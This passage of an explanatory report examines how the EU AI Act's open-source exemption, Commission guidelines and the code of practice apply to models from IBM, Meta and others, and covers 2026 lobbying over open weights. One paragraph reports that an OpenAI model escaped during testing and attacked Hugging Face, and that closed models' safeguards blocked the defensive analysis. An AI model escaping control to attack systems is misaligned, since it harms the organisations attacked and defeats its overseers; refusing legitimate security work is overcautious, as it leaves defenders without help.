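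The MEPs' first reason was Llama's licence, which they said prohibited the use of Llama to train other AI systems and made any highly successful business built on it negotiate a special licence. The complaint about special licences was accurate, but Meta had already dropped the training prohibition with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It instead required developers who use Llama's outputs to train a model they distribute to put "Llama" at the start of that model's name. The MEPs' other reason was that companies were withholding code and information about training data, which small firms needed to judge the legal risks of building on a model.

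When the Open Source Initiative published its definition the previous October, a Meta spokesperson had told The Verge that there was no single definition of open source AI, because older definitions did not capture the complexity of current models. That argument is reasonable for training data, which even free-software advocates disagree about, but it is a poor defence of limiting who may use the model, because the older definitions address such limits directly.

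### The Commission's guidelines

In July 2025, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

Under the guidelines, a licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the provider loses the exemption. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

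- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on redistributing the model or its components;
- a restriction that applies once a user passes a certain size, such as a number of monthly active users;
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A licence may require people to credit the developer and to release modified versions under comparable terms. Developers may also verify users for security reasons, if they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. They may set proportionate and objective restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Traditional open source licences do not allow such restrictions, because they bar discrimination against any field of use.

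To qualify, developers must publish the model's weights and enough information about its architecture and use for others to run, modify and integrate it. The information on use must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it into a system. The Commission does not require training code, or any description of the training data beyond the summary that every provider must publish.

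The MEPs got the licence requirement they wanted, but not the requirements on code and data. Jordan Maris said a big technology company had proposed to lawmakers that open source AI should mean open weights. The exemption is close to that proposal, but it also requires a genuinely open licence. A model can qualify for it without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

### What counts as charging for a model

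A provider also loses the exemption if it monetises the model. Recital 103 of the EU AI Act says monetisation includes making money through "technical support or other services" related to an AI component. Taken literally, that would exclude much of the open-source industry, since companies such as Red Hat give software away and sell support for it.

The Commission interprets the recital more narrowly. Paid support counts as monetisation if users must buy it to access the model, or if the model would not work without it. Optional support does not count, and neither does a premium version with extra features, as long as the open model remains free and usable. A provider also monetises a model if it charges for commercial use while allowing academic use for free, or if it offers the model only on its own website and charges users or shows them advertisements. Collecting users' personal data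 counts too, unless the provider needs the data purely for security and makes no commercial gain from it.

This narrow interpretation benefits companies that use open models to attract customers for other services. It is also one of the parts of the guidelines most open to challenge, because the recital mentions support services without stating that they must be compulsory.

### Three models

IBM released Granite 3.0 8B in October 2024 under Apache 2.0, an open source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. The model has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, training took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, enough to make it a general-purpose model but far below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. IBM publishes the weights and describes the architecture and intended uses. It also sells access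 to Granite through its own platform, but customers can download the same model free elsewhere, so the sales are not monetisation under the guidelines. Granite therefore qualifies for the exemption, though IBM must still provide a copyright policy and a training summary.

Meta trained **Llama 3.1 70B** on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so it is below the systemic-risk threshold too. The weights are public and free. But under the licence, a company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. The Commission's test is whether the licence restricts use, and its example of a threshold for monthly active users matches Meta's clause almost exactly. The model therefore does not qualify, even though the clause affects only a handful of companies, and Meta has all the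 ordinary duties of a provider. Llama's separate list of prohibited uses might pass as a set of safety restrictions, but the user threshold would still disqualify the model.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the paper's figure and is nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold. The Act therefore presumes that the model has systemic risk, and no licence could bring it within the exemption.

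Meta could try to rebut that presumption by arguing that the 405B model, which dates from July 2024, does not match the most advanced models despite the computation used to train it. That would be easy to argue by late 2026. Meta could not rely on its safety measures, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing a systemic risk that still exists. If Meta succeeded, the 405B model would have the ordinary duties and no exemption, like the 70B.

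All three models were on the market before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect providers to retrain old models, or to recover information about training data if that would be disproportionately difficult, but they must disclose and justify any gaps.

### The code of practice

While the Commission prepared its guidelines, independent experts drafted a code of practice that providers could sign to show compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models. Drafting ran from autumn 2024 to July 2025 and gave open-source advocates and large companies another chance to influence the rules.

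The Open Source Initiative objected to early drafts of the code because they required providers to adopt acceptable use policies and prohibit certain uses of their models. An open source licence cannot do this, so developers would have had to choose between following the code and being open source. The Initiative also argued that the restrictions would be unenforceable, since anyone who downloads a model can ignore them. It raised the problem after the first draft, saw no improvement in the second, and then wrote to the chairs with other organisations. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, made the policies optional and exempted open source AI from having to prohibit certain downstream uses. The Initiative credits its own campaign for the change, and the order of events supports this, although other participants may have asked for the same thing.

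Meta's objections were broader. In February 2025, while the second draft was under discussion, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, called the requirements unworkable and said Meta would not sign the code as it stood. In July he announced that Meta would not sign the final version either, saying it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta is very unlikely to have objected to the acceptable use policies that troubled the Open Source Initiative, since it already attaches one to Llama.

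The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists IBM and Mistral as signatories as of 4 August 2025, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. IBM and Meta, the Alliance's two founders, thus took opposite positions on the main instrument for complying with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply, and the Commission has warned that they may get more requests for information.

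### Changes and enforcement in 2026

The EU's simplification law of July 2026, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, did not change the exemption for models. The law mainly delays the rules for high-risk systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that it did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models. It also did not amend Article 53 or Article 2(12).

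Two changes nevertheless affect open developers. One is the European Union's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to open-source image generators because Article 2(12) does not exempt prohibited systems. It covers systems intended to produce such images, and systems that foreseeably produce them without significant technical modification and lack reasonable safeguards. Under the recitals, the corrections a provider should make when people get around its safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, including whether the release was open source.

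The other change is to Article 25(4), which requires companies that sell high-risk systems to make written agreements with their suppliers about the information and technical access they need. Suppliers who publish components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The new wording adds AI models to the supplies that need an agreement, and still excludes general-purpose models from the exemption. Read literally, it would require IBM to have a contract with every company that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded Granite model, including companies IBM does not know about. The rule will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the Commission has time to explain how this should work.

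The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for models since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to recall one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall of an open model would not reach copies already downloaded, which was also a problem with the shutdown duty in California's SB 1047.

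Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. According to the headline of Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the requests went to dozens of companies. They followed several security incidents at large AI laboratories. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the recipients.

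It is therefore unclear how many publishers of open models had to answer. The exemption would not protect them from questions about copyright, and it would not cover models with systemic risk. The systemic-risk limit will matter more as open developers train larger models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) applied this limit to Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Meta had not decided whether to publish that model's weights.

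### Meta's request and the final Act

In September 2023, Meta asked governments to exempt openly licensed models from all of Parliament's duties for foundation models. The table compares that request with the current law.

| Duty | Meta's request for open models | Qualifying open model | Open systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | No | No, but basic information must be public | Yes |
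| Reporting on energy use | No | No | Yes, in the technical documentation |
| Summary of training content | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Not in Parliament's list; Meta opposed copyright rules in the Act | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | No | No | Yes |
| Quality management system | No | No | No |
| EU representative | Not in Parliament's list | No | Yes, if the provider is outside the EU |

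Meta got much of what it wanted for models below the systemic-risk threshold, but only part of this came from the exemption. Negotiators dropped the requirement for a quality management system for all general-purpose models and kept risk assessment only for those with systemic risk, so these changes benefit closed models just as much. Below the threshold, an open licence also exempts providers from supplying the documentation, including its energy figures, and from appointing a representative.

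Meta failed to get an exemption from the copyright requirements or for its largest models, and the guidelines later excluded its smaller models too. The smaller models could qualify if Meta removed the user threshold from its licence and the other restrictions passed the Commission's test.

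## Whether open-source advocacy serves the largest companies

Critics of open-source advocacy say that exemptions spare large companies duties they could easily afford to meet, that open releases strengthen those companies' hold on the tools and computing power everyone else needs, and that companies call models open when they aren't. The evidence is strongest for the third complaint. The other two are partly right, but small developers and researchers also gain from open models, and companies that sell closed models have commercial reasons to want open competitors regulated.

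### Duties that large companies could afford

The AI Act's exemption depends on how a provider releases a model, not the provider's size, so IBM gets the same relief as a group of volunteers. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance with the Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add as much as 17% to development costs. IBM or Meta could easily afford that sum, but it could end a volunteer project. However, the estimates cover the Act's duties generally, and the exemption for models removes only a few of them, so it probably saves providers much less.

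A large company might value the secrecy more than the money. Yew and colleagues study "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They consider how companies might use the open-source exemption to hurt competition and hide important details. They cite a historical parallel in Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

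Under the Commission's guidelines, a company could train a model to just below the systemic-risk threshold and publish it under a standard open source licence. It could then keep its testing and its choice of training data secret, as Paul Keller warned, and still sell hosting or optional support. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documentation so far of companies doing this under the Act, so it remains a prediction based on companies' incentives.

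The companies that can best afford the duties benefit least from the exemption. It excludes systemic-risk models, which the richest developers compete over, and the licence for Meta's Llama models does not meet its terms. Some early supporters of the exemption, including Creative Commons and Wikimedia, had no model to sell, and another, EleutherAI, published its models for research. These groups had good reasons to want some exemption, but those reasons do not justify every version of it.

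Lawmakers could have limited the exemption to small providers, since the Act already adjusts some rules to a provider's size. That would have addressed the critics' objection, but it would also have removed one reason for large companies to publish models under genuinely open licences. The exemption is worth so little to these companies that removing it would probably have had little effect.

### Tools, computing power and developers

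The best-known argument that openness entrenches large companies comes from David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which Nature published in November 2024. Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal, and West co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. The paper divides AI into models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and examines what openness changes in each.

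They accept that an open model is useful because people can inspect it, reuse it and build on it. But downloading the weights does not give anyone the training data, the workers who label data and rate a model's answers, or the computing power to train a competitor. A few companies still control most of these resources after a model is released.

Developers build most AI models with free frameworks that began inside large companies, chiefly Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow. According to Widder and two co-authors, these companies benefit when outsiders adopt their tools, because they can easily bring the outsiders' work into their own products and hire people who already know the software. Most of this work also runs on Nvidia's chips, through its proprietary CUDA software. The three conclude that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI, and that companies use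 talk of openness to shape regulation in ways that can increase that concentration.

A more recent release fits much of this description. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer the weights through their cloud services, and Meta recommends PyTorch tools for customising the model. Meta also advertises that the model runs on a desktop setup, which consists of two Apple computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. In a developer survey in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% of 1,411 respondents named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a difficulty, more than named any other.

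But smaller hosting companies, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, also run Muse Spark Open. Customers can therefore switch hosts and keep the same model, which is impossible when only the developer has the weights. Open releases have also helped new competitors enter the market. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese developers built seven of those eight. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, handles only part of the market, and some Chinese developers are very large companies themselves. Still, these figures count against the claim that open releases mainly strengthen the American companies that began them.

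Small developers and researchers gain in more direct ways. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Brookings, a US think tank, argues that open weights let anyone build and sell a "harness", the software that fits a model to a task such as programming. It says a closed provider will build only a few. This overstates the difference, since outsiders also pay for access to closed models and build products on them.

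A security breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better example. The company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). OpenAI later disclosed that the attacker was one of its own models, which had escaped during testing. Hugging Face could not have relied on the closed providers to make an exception in time. This does not refute Widder, Whittaker and West's argument that open models, however useful, do not by themselves redistribute power, because Hugging Face still depended on somebody else to train the model.

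### Models that companies call open

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, tested the word "open" in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024). They examined more than 45 systems that generate text or images, and rated each as open, partly open or closed on 14 points:

- six on availability, including the code, the training data, the weights and the licence;
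- six on documentation, such as a scientific paper, a description of the architecture and a data sheet;
- two on access, through a software package or an online interface.

They found that many models described as open source were open-weight at best, and that many providers disclosed little about their training and fine-tuning data. BLOOMZ, from an international research collaboration, and OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, were among the most open. Meta's Llama models scored poorly. The overall ranking is rough because it weights every criterion equally, so releasing a scientific paper counts as much as releasing the training data, but the gap in data disclosure does not depend on the scoring.

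Liesenfeld and Dingemanse conclude that openness comes in degrees, so each part of an AI system should be measured. IBM also said that openness comes in degrees, but treated this as a reason not to define the term at the Alliance's launch. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also warned that if the AI Act's exemption depended on a single feature, such as the licence, companies would concentrate their lobbying on it. The Commission later set strict licence requirements but required little information about data, the area where the study had found providers most secretive.

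Two years later, Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate the problem, though the result depends on which releases it considered notable. In the introduction to the same report, Krikorian praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model with its weights, data and training code, so full openness is possible, but the prominent developers don't choose it.

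A company that withholds its data recipe is open-washing only if it also uses a misleading label. Labels have become somewhat more accurate. Meta called Llama open source for years, but it describes Muse Spark Open as "open-weight", though the product's name suggests more openness.

### The case against the closed laboratories

Supporters of open models say their opponents are the ones acting out of self-interest. In autumn 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would benefit their own models and could concentrate control of AI in their hands. He thought scientists who spread doomsday scenarios were helping those who wanted to ban open-source research. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) also quotes Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, who called such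 efforts "a classic regulatory capture approach" and compared them to Microsoft's old opposition to open-source competitors of Windows and Office.

LeCun and Padilla worked for the Alliance's two founders, but the incentive they described exists. A rule that only a closed developer can follow, such as a duty to shut down every copy of a model, removes competitors who give their models away. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had acknowledged in April 2023 that there were "near-term and commercial incentives against open source". He also worried that a future system might be too dangerous to publish.

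The evidence that closed laboratories sought a ban is thinner. In July 2026 David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months (*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026). Anthropic responded that it had never advocated a ban (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). It did want a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which US officials accuse Chinese developers of doing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026), but he did not reject a ban outright.

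LeCun's charge therefore plausibly describes the companies' incentives, but it hasn't been shown to describe what all three asked for. It also doesn't settle what an open developer should have to disclose, because stricter rules could be good even if Google wants them for selfish reasons.

### What IBM, Meta and the chipmakers gain

IBM supported the open-source operating system Linux in the 1990s and bought Red Hat in 2019. Its customers are mostly businesses that pay for software, consulting and help running their systems. IBM can make money whichever AI model they choose, and a free model with a simple licence makes its other products and services easier to sell.

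Meta earns most of its money from advertising. In a July 2024 essay, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that releasing models openly did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to them was not its business. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform, as Meta does on Apple's phones. Meta therefore had a reason to make good models cheap and widely available, since that hurts OpenAI and Google more than Meta. That incentive weakens if Meta starts selling access itself, and by 2026 it was offering developers its Muse models through its own online service.

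Chipmakers have the simplest interest in open models. These models could increase chip sales by spreading the use of AI, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune. Nvidia gains whether the model is American or Chinese, and whatever its licence. AMD and Intel have another reason to favour open models, because customers who can run a model on any hardware don't have to buy from Nvidia.

These companies can therefore jointly oppose restrictions on open weights without agreeing on what openness should mean. A licence that charges large users would suit Meta, inconvenience IBM's customers and matter little to Nvidia.

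### Meta's releases in 2026

Meta's decisions in 2026 followed its commercial position more closely than its statements about openness.

| Month | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Kept them closed |
| August | Muse Glimmer | Published them under a permissive licence |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Had not decided |
| October | Muse Wonder | Kept them closed |
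| October | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Published them under a restrictive licence |

Muse Glimmer is a small model that runs on a personal computer. When Meta released it, Zuckerberg published an essay warning against the concentration of advanced AI in a few companies, institutions or governments, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and did so on 15 October; PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms the version. By then Meta had released version 1.3, which its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called its biggest jump in performance yet, as Constantin reported. Meta does not appear to have announced since then whether it will publish that model's weights.

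A few days before the October release, Meta introduced Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it keeps proprietary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons. The security concern may be sincere, and Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. But closed laboratories also cite security. Meta tends to publish models that are small or no longer its best, and to keep the one that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic proprietary.

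The licence for Muse Spark Open supports the same conclusion. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) welcomed the model as the strongest American open-weight release at the time but criticised its terms. Products that use it must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a list of prohibited uses. Companies above a revenue limit, which Lambert puts at $20 million a month, need a separate licence to deploy it in products. He expects many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

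The revenue limit would disqualify the model from the AI Act's exemption, much as the user threshold disqualifies Llama. Meta asked EU governments for a broad exemption in 2023, but three years later it chose terms that forfeit the exemption they adopted. Meta evidently cares more about controlling how large companies use its models than about avoiding the paperwork.

Meta is also inconsistent about distillation. In his August essay, Zuckerberg defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", but the conditions in the Muse licence extend to the model's outputs. Lambert thinks this leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs.

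IBM's record is more consistent. It released Granite 4.0 in October 2025 under the same Apache 2.0 licence as Granite 3.0. That December, IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university-led comparison of what developers disclose. This was the highest score, and the average was about 40. But IBM has given up little by being open, because its Granite models are small and do not compete with the most advanced ones. It has never had to decide whether to give away a model that others would pay a lot for.

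### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the US government was debating restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which many American companies had begun to use. Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting. These measures would also have affected American businesses that relied on the models.

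On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, but Willison writes that Microsoft had "shepherded" it. The letter did not mention China. It asked policymakers to:

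- give startups and researchers more access to computing power;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods;
- avoid premature restrictions on open models;
- use targeted legal measures against the theft of closed models' capabilities, without restricting distillation in general.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these three companies would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google then signed. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Amazon, Red Hat and EleutherAI but not Anthropic. The AI Alliance is not on the list either, so its founders made the case under their own names.

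Most of the large technology companies behind the letter had a business interest in open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Microsoft and Google sell access to them, and many supporters also wanted to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also signed, however, which complicates that explanation. Signing such a letter also requires little of a company, since it commits nobody to publishing anything.

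The Decoder reports that the administration backed off for the time being after the industry objected, although it was also said to favour bans on specific models over a general ban. The letter was only part of that pressure, so its effect is hard to isolate. Open models are also excluded from a new federal framework for testing the cyber capabilities of advanced models before release. Tech Brew suggests that officials saw little point in reviewing safeguards that anyone can remove from a downloaded model, and wanted to encourage American companies to publish more open models. This exclusion is broader than the EU's exemption, which does not cover models with systemic risk, but the American framework is voluntary.

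Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is easy to confuse with the AI Alliance. IBM, Red Hat and Hugging Face belong to both. The new group has the narrower purpose of building and sharing open AI tools for defending computer systems. Its other founders include Cisco, Cloudflare, Databricks and Salesforce. SiliconANGLE does not name Meta among the founders.
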